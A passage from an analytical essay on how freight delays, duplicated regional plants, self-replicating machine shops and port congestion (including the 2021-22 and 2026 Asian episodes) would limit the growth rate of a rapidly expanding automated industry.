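O_n is the element's share of the factory's mass, I_n is its share of the soil, and E_n is the fraction of it that the factory can extract from the soil. Lunar soil is 13.2% iron, and the team assumed that the factory could extract 93% of it. A factory that is half iron would need about 4 kg of soil per kilogram of factory. But the soil contains only 14.4 parts per million of copper, so a factory that is 1% copper would need almost 750 kg.

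A factory that used all 84 elements in the team's estimate for American industry would need 2,984 kg of soil per kilogram for full closure. A design limited to 18 elements would need only 45 kg. In both cases, 2 to 14 kg would be enough for more than 90% closure. Earth has much richer ores, but a region on Earth can probably also make most of its machinery by weight from common local materials and avoid a great deal of trouble by importing the rest.

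A 2024 proposal on LessWrong applies the same idea to a machine shop in a metal box about a metre across and weighing 50 kg. AI in a distant data centre would control the robot arms and small machine tools inside. The box's inputs would be 92% steel, 6% lubricant and cutting fluid, and 2% everything else, including electronics, copper wire and grinding wheels. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) distinguishes a single unit that copies itself from a factory whose specialised machines make one another. The box is close to a single unit, although at first someone else would have to supply the steel.

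The proposal estimates that the box could copy itself in about five weeks. The estimate starts from the year or so that a machinist would take to build an ordinary machine shop. Tools a fifth of the size should work five times as fast, because they move at the same speed over shorter distances, and the robot works about four times as many hours as the machinist. Doubling the result to allow for clumsiness gives 1/5 × 1/4 × 2, or a tenth of a year. That is faster than the "months to a year" that Freitas and Merkle suggest for a typical machine shop or industrial park. Nobody has built the box to test the estimate.

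Engineers who commented on the proposal doubted that so few imports would be enough. One pointed out that machine shops use up many carbide cutting tools, which the box couldn't make. The proposer replied that the box could use hardened steel tools instead, as machinists did in the past. Steel tools would increase closure but make the box slower, and the same is likely true of many substitutes for imported parts.

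If the proposal is roughly right, freight would hardly slow it. The imported 2% weighs about 1 kg per box, so flying it across the Pacific would cost $4 to $9. But the mean lag depends on value rather than weight, and electronics are worth far more per kilogram than steel. Suppose imported parts make up half the cost, and everything else is local and instant. The equation for uneven lags is then

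A = g × (0.5 + 0.5·e^(gτ))

If industry doubled every 35 days without freight, a five-day flight would raise the doubling time to about 37 days, and a 41-day sea journey would raise it to 49. Air freight would therefore avoid most of the delay caused by sea freight. But if the electronics also took 100 days to make, the doubling time would be 67 days without freight, and the flight would add another day and a half.

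The imported parts are a more serious problem for capacity. Once any stockpile is gone, a system that imports 2% of its parts can grow only as fast as the supply of those parts. If the world's chipmakers double their output every two years, they can't keep up for long with machine shops that double every five weeks. Even the weight of the parts eventually becomes a problem. Suppose the lunar factory were on Earth and imported 5% of its mass. After 20 doublings, it would weigh about 105 million tonnes, and doubling again would require more than 5 million tonnes of imported parts. Four doublings after that, the parts would weigh more than all the cargo that aircraft now carry in a year.

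### Duplicate plants

Making each region self-sufficient requires more plants, and some of them may be too small to be efficient. Engineers often estimate that the capital cost of a process plant rises with its capacity to the power of 0.6. By this rule, two half-size plants cost 32% more than one full-size plant, and ten plants of a tenth the size cost 2.5 times as much.

Splitting production between regions can easily slow growth more than freight does, because growth depends on how much an industry produces with its capital. If all capital became 32% more expensive, a doubling time of 365 days would rise to 482, whereas shipping every machine from China to Chicago would raise it to only 394. But if industry could double every 30 days without freight, two self-sufficient regions would double about every 45 days, compared with 53 if all capital were shipped from China. Splitting production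 between ten regions would still be slower than shipping, with a doubling time of about 80 days.

Growth reduces this penalty. When demand for a product doubles, someone has to build a second full-size plant anyway, and that plant can go in another region. The world already has many steelworks, motor factories and machine-tool makers, so the rule mostly overstates the cost of duplicating them. Scale is a lasting obstacle only for products that need only one or two plants worldwide, and many of those, such as EUV machines, are valuable enough to ship by air.

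### How quickly production can move

Recent attempts to relocate production have taken years. TSMC announced its first fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It blamed part of the delay on a shortage of skilled workers. In 2025, the most advanced AI processors made in Arizona still had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. Apple's suppliers began assembling iPhones in India in 2017, and by early 2025 they were making about a fifth of the world's iPhones there, though many parts still came from China. Tesla reached 95% local parts in Shanghai just over three and a half years after breaking ground, which is probably close to the fastest possible for a complex product with today's methods.

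Foreign carmakers in the United States show that a new region can eventually supply most of its own parts. Some Hyundai, Kia, Honda and Toyota models built there now have a very high share of American and Canadian content, according to the Chicago Fed. But Honda has been making cars in Ohio since 1982, so their example is poor evidence that clusters can move quickly.

Automation would remove the shortage of skilled workers and speed up construction. At six months per tier, the upper end of Binder's estimate for robot crews, five tiers would still take two and a half years if suppliers waited until their customers' plants were running before building their own. If one system planned all five tiers and built them at the same time, the cluster could be ready in little more than six months, plus the time to test its products.

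A fast-growing industry wouldn't have to move existing plants to form clusters. If it doubles every year, seven-eighths of its capacity after three years will be new and can be built anywhere. The delay in building clusters would therefore matter most in the first few doublings, when the industry still depends on older factories separated by oceans.

### Exposure to a local disaster

A cluster that holds little stock can stop quickly. In the late 1990s, an ice storm in the American Midwest made roads impassable and cut off suppliers in Indiana and Illinois. Toyota had to close its plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, for nearly a day (Murphy 1999, *JIT When ASAP Isn't Good Enough*).

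A more serious case was the fire in February 1997 that destroyed the factory near Toyota City that made almost all of Toyota's brake-proportioning valves. Toyota had only a few hours' supply and soon had to stop most of its production in Japan. But nearby suppliers, including some that had never made brake parts, set up temporary production within days, and most of Toyota's assembly lines were running again in about a week. The recovery was faster because so many capable firms were close together, but their proximity would not have helped if an earthquake had damaged them all.

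Several clusters would be safer than one. If an industry had eight equal clusters and lost one, it would lose an eighth of its capacity. At a doubling time of one year, the other seven would replace that in about 70 days, provided they could make everything the lost cluster made. If the lost cluster had been the only source of an essential part, the others would have to rely on their stocks of that part until one of them learned to make it.

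## Congestion when freight volumes grow quickly

All the journey times so far assume that ships, berths and trucks have room for the cargo. An industry that doubled every year might outgrow this capacity, and its goods would then spend longer in queues even if better logistics shortened the rest of the journey. Container shipping has become badly congested twice since 2021, and both times traffic had grown far more slowly than that.

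### Why queues grow faster than traffic

Suppose a port has a single berth, ships arrive at random, and unloading times vary at random too. If the berth is busy for a share ρ of the time, the average ship waits

ρ/(1 − ρ)

service times before it can dock. (A service time is the average time a ship spends at the berth.) The wait is 1 service time at 50% use, 4 at 80% and 19 at 95%. If unloading takes a day, a ship at the busiest of these berths waits 19 days for one day's work.

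The wait rises so steeply because idle berth time can't be saved for later. When several ships arrive together, the port can clear the queue only by using time when the berth would otherwise have been empty, and at 95% use that is only 5% of the time.

A 19% rise in traffic takes a berth from 80% use to 95%. PortNews' *Global seaborne trade growth to grind to a halt in 2026* (2026) reports that UNCTAD forecasts 3.3% growth in container trade in 2026. At that rate, the 19% rise would take more than five years. If traffic doubled every year, it would take three months.

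Unlike the port in this model, most real ports have many berths, and the wait is much shorter if a ship can use any of them. With ten shared berths, the wait is 0.2 service times at 80% use and 1.7 at 95%. This is an eightfold increase, compared with about fivefold for the single berth, so a large port can seem to have plenty of spare capacity until shortly before it runs out.

Container ships also follow timetables, which keeps queues short when the ships are punctual. Late ships tend to arrive in bunches, which Sea-Intelligence considers an overlooked cause of congestion in Asia, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *Vessel bunching emerges as reason behind Asian ports congestion*.

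The formula also assumes that a berth works at the same speed however long the queue is. In practice, containers pile up in the yard when the port is congested, and cranes have to move the upper ones to reach those underneath. Unloading therefore slows down when many ships are waiting.

The formula gives an average for steady traffic, so it is little use for predicting what happens after a closure. Suppose a port closes for three days while ships keep coming. If it normally runs at 80% of capacity, it can clear the backlog within 12 days of reopening, but at 95% it needs 57 days.

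### The surge of 2021 and 2022

AMRO's *Covid Congestion and Trade Fever in the ASEAN+3* (2021) reports that exports from most East and Southeast Asian economies were well above their pre-pandemic levels by the end of 2020, and that fast-growing demand from the United States and Europe pushed them higher in 2021. Los Angeles and Long Beach, the main US ports for Asian goods, handled about 20 million TEU (one TEU is equivalent to one 20-foot container) in 2021, 18% more than in 2019. Infections among dockworkers, a shortage of truck trailers and full warehouses made it harder to get the containers out of the ports.

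Before the pandemic, container ships rarely had to wait outside the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. In January 2022 the queue reached 109 ships, according to the Marine Exchange of Southern California. Flexport found that the time between cargo leaving a Chinese factory and leaving the US port rose from under 50 days in 2019 to about 110 in early 2022.

If every machine took 60 days longer to arrive, a one-year doubling time would increase by at most 42 days under the 0.69τ limit, but a 30-day doubling time would increase to 60 days.

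Shipping lines responded by sending more ships, but extra ships only lengthen the queue when berths are the bottleneck. DHL (2022) lists the number of ships in service among the causes of congestion, citing Sea-Intelligence's finding that it reached a high point towards the end of the 2021 peak season.

Recovery took most of 2022. At the peak in January, delays took 13.8% of the world's container ship capacity out of use, according to Sea-Intelligence figures in PortNews (2024). Freight News' *Indications of some easing of congestion* (2022) reported in June that the share was still 10.5%. The queue of ships off California cleared in November, partly because demand had fallen and importers had switched to other ports.

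Sea-Intelligence (2022) expected the share to return to its normal level of about 2% by early 2023, but any return was temporary. Sea-Intelligence's *New Baseline for Delay Absorption* (2026) reports an average of 5.3% for 2023 to 2026, compared with 2.2% for 2011 to 2019.

### Asian ports since July 2026

The congestion of 2026 began when storms hit ports that were already busy. Importers had expected a normal year, but new US tariffs set off a rush of imports that lasted from May to mid-October, according to MHL News' *Import Cargo Still Strong as Peak Season Winds Down* (2026). In mid-July, Typhoon Bavi disrupted ship operations at Shanghai for about four days, according to People's Daily Online's *Shanghai Port's single-day container throughput hits record high of 203,881 TEUs* (2026). Typhoon Dolphin closed the port for about 70 hours in August, and Typhoon Saudel shut Ningbo's terminals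 again at the end of that month.

Sea-Intelligence found that only 21% of ships reached Shanghai on time in July. Apart from the pandemic, that was the lowest share in 14 years of records, according to PortNews (2026), and punctuality fell at all 14 of Asia's busiest ports. After Typhoon Dolphin, the number of ships waiting off Shanghai rose from 24 to 139 in two weeks, according to Flexport's *A Record Typhoon Season is Removing Capacity from China's Biggest Ports*.

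Reported waits for these ships vary a lot. PortNews' *Global port congestion strands record 4.31m TEU* gives a maximum of 12 days at Shanghai's Yangshan terminal. PortNews' *Typhoon Dolphin leaves Shanghai and Ningbo with multi-day vessel queues* cites a Kuehne+Nagel average of 3.95 days for the whole port in mid-August. Both could be right, because a ship's wait depended on its terminal, size and shipping line. In late August, the largest ships of the Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd alliance waited five to seven days at Yangshan, while other lines' ships waited seven to eleven, according to PortNews' *Typhoon Saudel shuts China's Ningbo terminals*.

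Cargo could wait much longer than any ship. *200艘船在外锚地等待靠泊，实探上海港* (张, 2026) describes an export container that failed to leave on three ships between 31 July and 16 August. Two of the ships skipped the port, and the third left the container behind because of a typhoon. Trucks queued for about ten hours to enter the terminals.

The delays then spread along the shipping routes. At Singapore, the average queue grew from 12 ships in August to 22 in September, and the wait rose from 1.9 days to 3.1, according to Xeneta data reported by PortNews. By November, DHL was reporting worse congestion in India and crowded yards in Europe, according to MundoMaritimo's *Retorno al Canal de Suez no garantiza una reducción de las tarifas* (2026).

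At the worst point in August, the shipping consultancy Linerlytica counted 4.31 million TEU of ship capacity waiting for berths. This was more than the 2022 peak of 4 million, but a smaller share of the fleet (12.6% instead of 15.7%) because the fleet had grown. Sea-Intelligence estimated that 8.5% of capacity was lost to delays, according to Daily Tribune's *Philippine shippers brace for longer Asia port delays* (2026). Only 0.5% of the fleet's capacity was idle, so hardly any spare ships were available, according to The Maritime Executive's *Port Congestion Sets New Record at 4.3M TEU in Stranded Volume*.

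Prices rose with the queues. By Xeneta's measure, sending a 40-foot container from China to the US West Coast cost $1,778 in September 2025 and $7,717 in early October 2026. By 20 November, the price from the Far East was $8,203, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Xeneta* (2026). That is about 15% below the February 2022 record of $9,699 given in MarineLink's *Xeneta Shares Weekly Ocean Container Shipping Market Update* (2026). The $8,203 figure is well above the $6,000 to $6,300 that Emiliani reported for early November, so price surveys differ too. Expensive fuel and the war with Iran account for part of the increase.

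The ports recovered faster than the shipping network. Ningbo raised its handling from 130,000 to 142,000 TEU a day, and the average wait there fell to about a day by 9 October, six weeks after the last of the three storms, according to PortNews' *Ningbo-Zhoushan clears typhoon backlog as berth waits fall to one day* (2026). Shanghai's average queue fell from 86 ships in September to 36 in October. But MundoMaritimo reports that shipping lines also skipped 35% of their planned loading calls there on services to North America, compared with none a year earlier. The queue was therefore shorter partly because ships had skipped the port and left cargo behind. Sea-Intelligence estimated in early October that congestion would take seven to ten months to return to its low level of June 2025.

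World demand for container shipping grew by only about 5% in the year to October, according to DHL's *Ocean Freight Market Update* (2026). Growth alone would probably not have caused this episode, but it left the ports with little spare capacity to recover from the storms. Drewry thinks the extra sailings that shipping lines kept running to carry the cargo may have made the congestion worse, according to MundoMaritimo's *Congestión en puertos asiáticos altera los itinerarios de portacontenedores a nivel global* (2026).

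Trade between China and India is a closer parallel to an industry that is building more of itself. New Indian factories need Chinese machinery and components, and the value of India's imports from China rose 27% in the five months to August. Freight rates on the route more than doubled from July, according to The Free Press Journal's *China-India Container Freight Rates More Than Double* (2026). Rates also rose because importers were stocking up before a festival season and new quality rules, and because shipping lines had moved ships to routes that paid better. An industry that could outbid other customers would attract ships in the same way, leaving those customers with the congestion.

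### What a yearly doubling would require

If all container freight doubled in a year and journeys took as long as they do now, it would need another 34.4 million TEU of ships. Shipyards are far from delivering that much in a year. DHL's *OFR Market Update* (September 2025) listed 10.7 million TEU of new ships due between 2026 and 2029, with 3.3 million in the busiest year. Shipping lines have since ordered many more, and Schuler reports that the order book equalled 47.8% of the fleet by November 2026. Even if every ship on order arrived today, freight that doubled every year would fill them all in less than seven months.

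| Equipment | Present position | Needed for the first doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Container ships | 34.4 million TEU, growing about 4% in 2026 | Another 34.4 million TEU |
| Quay cranes worldwide | Roughly 6,000, with a few hundred built each year | Another 6,000 |
| Berths at Shanghai | Handled 55 million TEU in 2025 | Nine more terminals like Yangshan's fourth phase |
| Trucks at Shanghai | About 30,000 on one very busy day | Another 30,000, and roads for them |

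The estimated number of cranes assumes that each handles 150,000 TEU a year and that the world's ports handle about 900 million. Yangshan's fourth phase is an automated terminal with seven berths and a planned capacity of 6.3 million TEU a year.

Materials would not be the main constraint on building more ships. Container ships contain very roughly three to four tonnes of steel per TEU, so doubling the container fleet would take 100 to 140 million tonnes, or 5% to 7% of the steel the world makes in a year. A yard takes about a year to build a large ship, but buyers now wait three or four years, mainly because the yards are full. More yards would shorten the wait.

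Trucks are easier still, since factories already make millions of heavy trucks a year, but the roads may be harder. For example, all the trucks serving Yangshan, on islands off the coast, use a single 32 km bridge.

Port terminals take years to build. Construction of Yangshan's fourth phase began in December 2014 and took three years. Rotterdam's latest harbour extension, Maasvlakte 2, took more than two decades from the first plans to the opening of its first terminals in 2015, though dredging and construction took less than half of that time. If traffic doubled every year and terminals took three years to build, a port would always need seven times as much capacity under construction as in use. If robots could build a terminal in six months, the port would need only 41% as much capacity under construction as in use.

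Some capacity would become available without any building. Ending every queue would have freed the 12.6% of the fleet that was waiting in August. The rest of the return to Suez would free more. Based on the sailing times used earlier, a weekly service from Shanghai to Rotterdam needs about 13 ships round the Cape but fewer than 11 through the canal. In 2024 such detours helped distance-weighted demand for ships grow 6%, nearly three times as fast as trade volume, according to UNCTAD's *Maritime trade under pressure* (2025). But if freight volumes doubled every year, freeing all the ships in the August queues would supply only about ten weeks of growth.

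The first doublings of an automated industry would demand much less than this, because the industry would start with a small share of the world's freight. If its share is 1%, the first doubling adds 1% to the world's traffic, and the first four add 15% in total, close to the increase that overwhelmed Los Angeles and Long Beach. The fifth adds another 16% of the original traffic in one year. Congestion would appear several years into the growth and then worsen quickly, unless clusters had cut the freight needed per machine by then.

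### Whether automated ports are faster

Automated terminals move containers with driverless vehicles and remotely controlled or automatic cranes. The best evidence suggests that they are cheaper to run but no faster. In a 2018 McKinsey survey, operating costs at automated ports were 15% to 35% lower, but productivity was also 7% to 15% lower. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, concluded in 2021 that automated ports are generally no more productive than conventional ones.

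Shanghai's port handled a record 5.135 million TEU in September as it recovered from typhoons, 6.2% more than a year earlier, according to The Maritime Executive's *Shanghai Moved a Staggering 5.1M TEU in September Recovering from Typhoons* (2026). The port credits automation for some of this performance, but it is assessing its own work, and it had an unusually large backlog of cargo. Without a comparison between its automated and conventional terminals under the same conditions, the record doesn't show that automation was responsible.

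These results are for today's equipment, which often handles exceptions such as a damaged container or a late truck poorly. Better AI might handle those well, but the cranes would still have to lift heavy boxes safely in the wind, so a severalfold increase in speed seems unlikely without a new design.

Automation could shorten queues even without faster cranes, by making unloading times more uniform. In the single-berth model, the wait halves if every ship takes exactly the same time to unload, so at 95% use it falls from 19 service times to 9.5. A terminal that opens its gates for 16 hours a day could also let through 50% more trucks by opening them for 24, which is enough for seven months of growth if freight doubles every year. Busy Asian ports already work around the clock, so they have less to gain from longer hours.

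### Building capacity ahead of demand

The congestion of the past few years is a poor guide to planned growth, because few people expected it. In 2020 and 2021, the order book for container ships was only 11% of the fleet's tonnage. Shipping lines then placed large orders during the boom, and many of those ships were delivered after it ended. An industry that planned to double every year could order ships and terminals years in advance. It would be making machines anyway, so it could also expand shipyards and crane factories as it grew.

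Spare berths would be cheap compared with the goods that pass through them. Yangshan's fourth phase cost about $2 billion, or about $320 for each TEU it can handle in a year. Suppose a typical TEU of cargo is worth $40,000 and industry doubles every year. A day's delay to the cargo would then cost about $75 per TEU. Adding a quarter more berths would lower berth use from 95% to 76% and cost about $55 per TEU in lost growth, so the extra berths would pay for themselves if they shortened the delay by about 18 hours. With ten shared berths and a service time of one day, they would shorten it by about a day and a half.

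However, even planned growth is hard to predict three years ahead. If a port authority expects traffic to double every 14 months and it actually doubles every 12, a port built to the forecast will be 26% too small after three years. If construction took six months, the shortfall would be only 5%. Faster construction therefore reduces congestion partly because planners don't have to forecast as far ahead.

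Tariffs and wars are harder to plan for. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Ports Had Busiest Week Ever for Containers, Says Bloomberg* (2026) reports that the American retail trade association expected soft import volumes at the start of 2026, yet September became the third-busiest month on its records. A fast-growing industry would presumably cause some trade disputes too.

Ports for large container ships also need things that factories can't make: sheltered water about 16 metres deep, land for a yard, and a route inland. Dredgers and robot crews could create much of this on an empty coast, as China did at Yangshan. In most countries, though, builders would first need permits. AI could prepare an application in a day, but that wouldn't make a court or local council decide any sooner. Canals are harder to expand than ports. The Panama Canal is cutting its daily transits in 2026 because drought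 has lowered its lakes, and building more ships would not increase its capacity.
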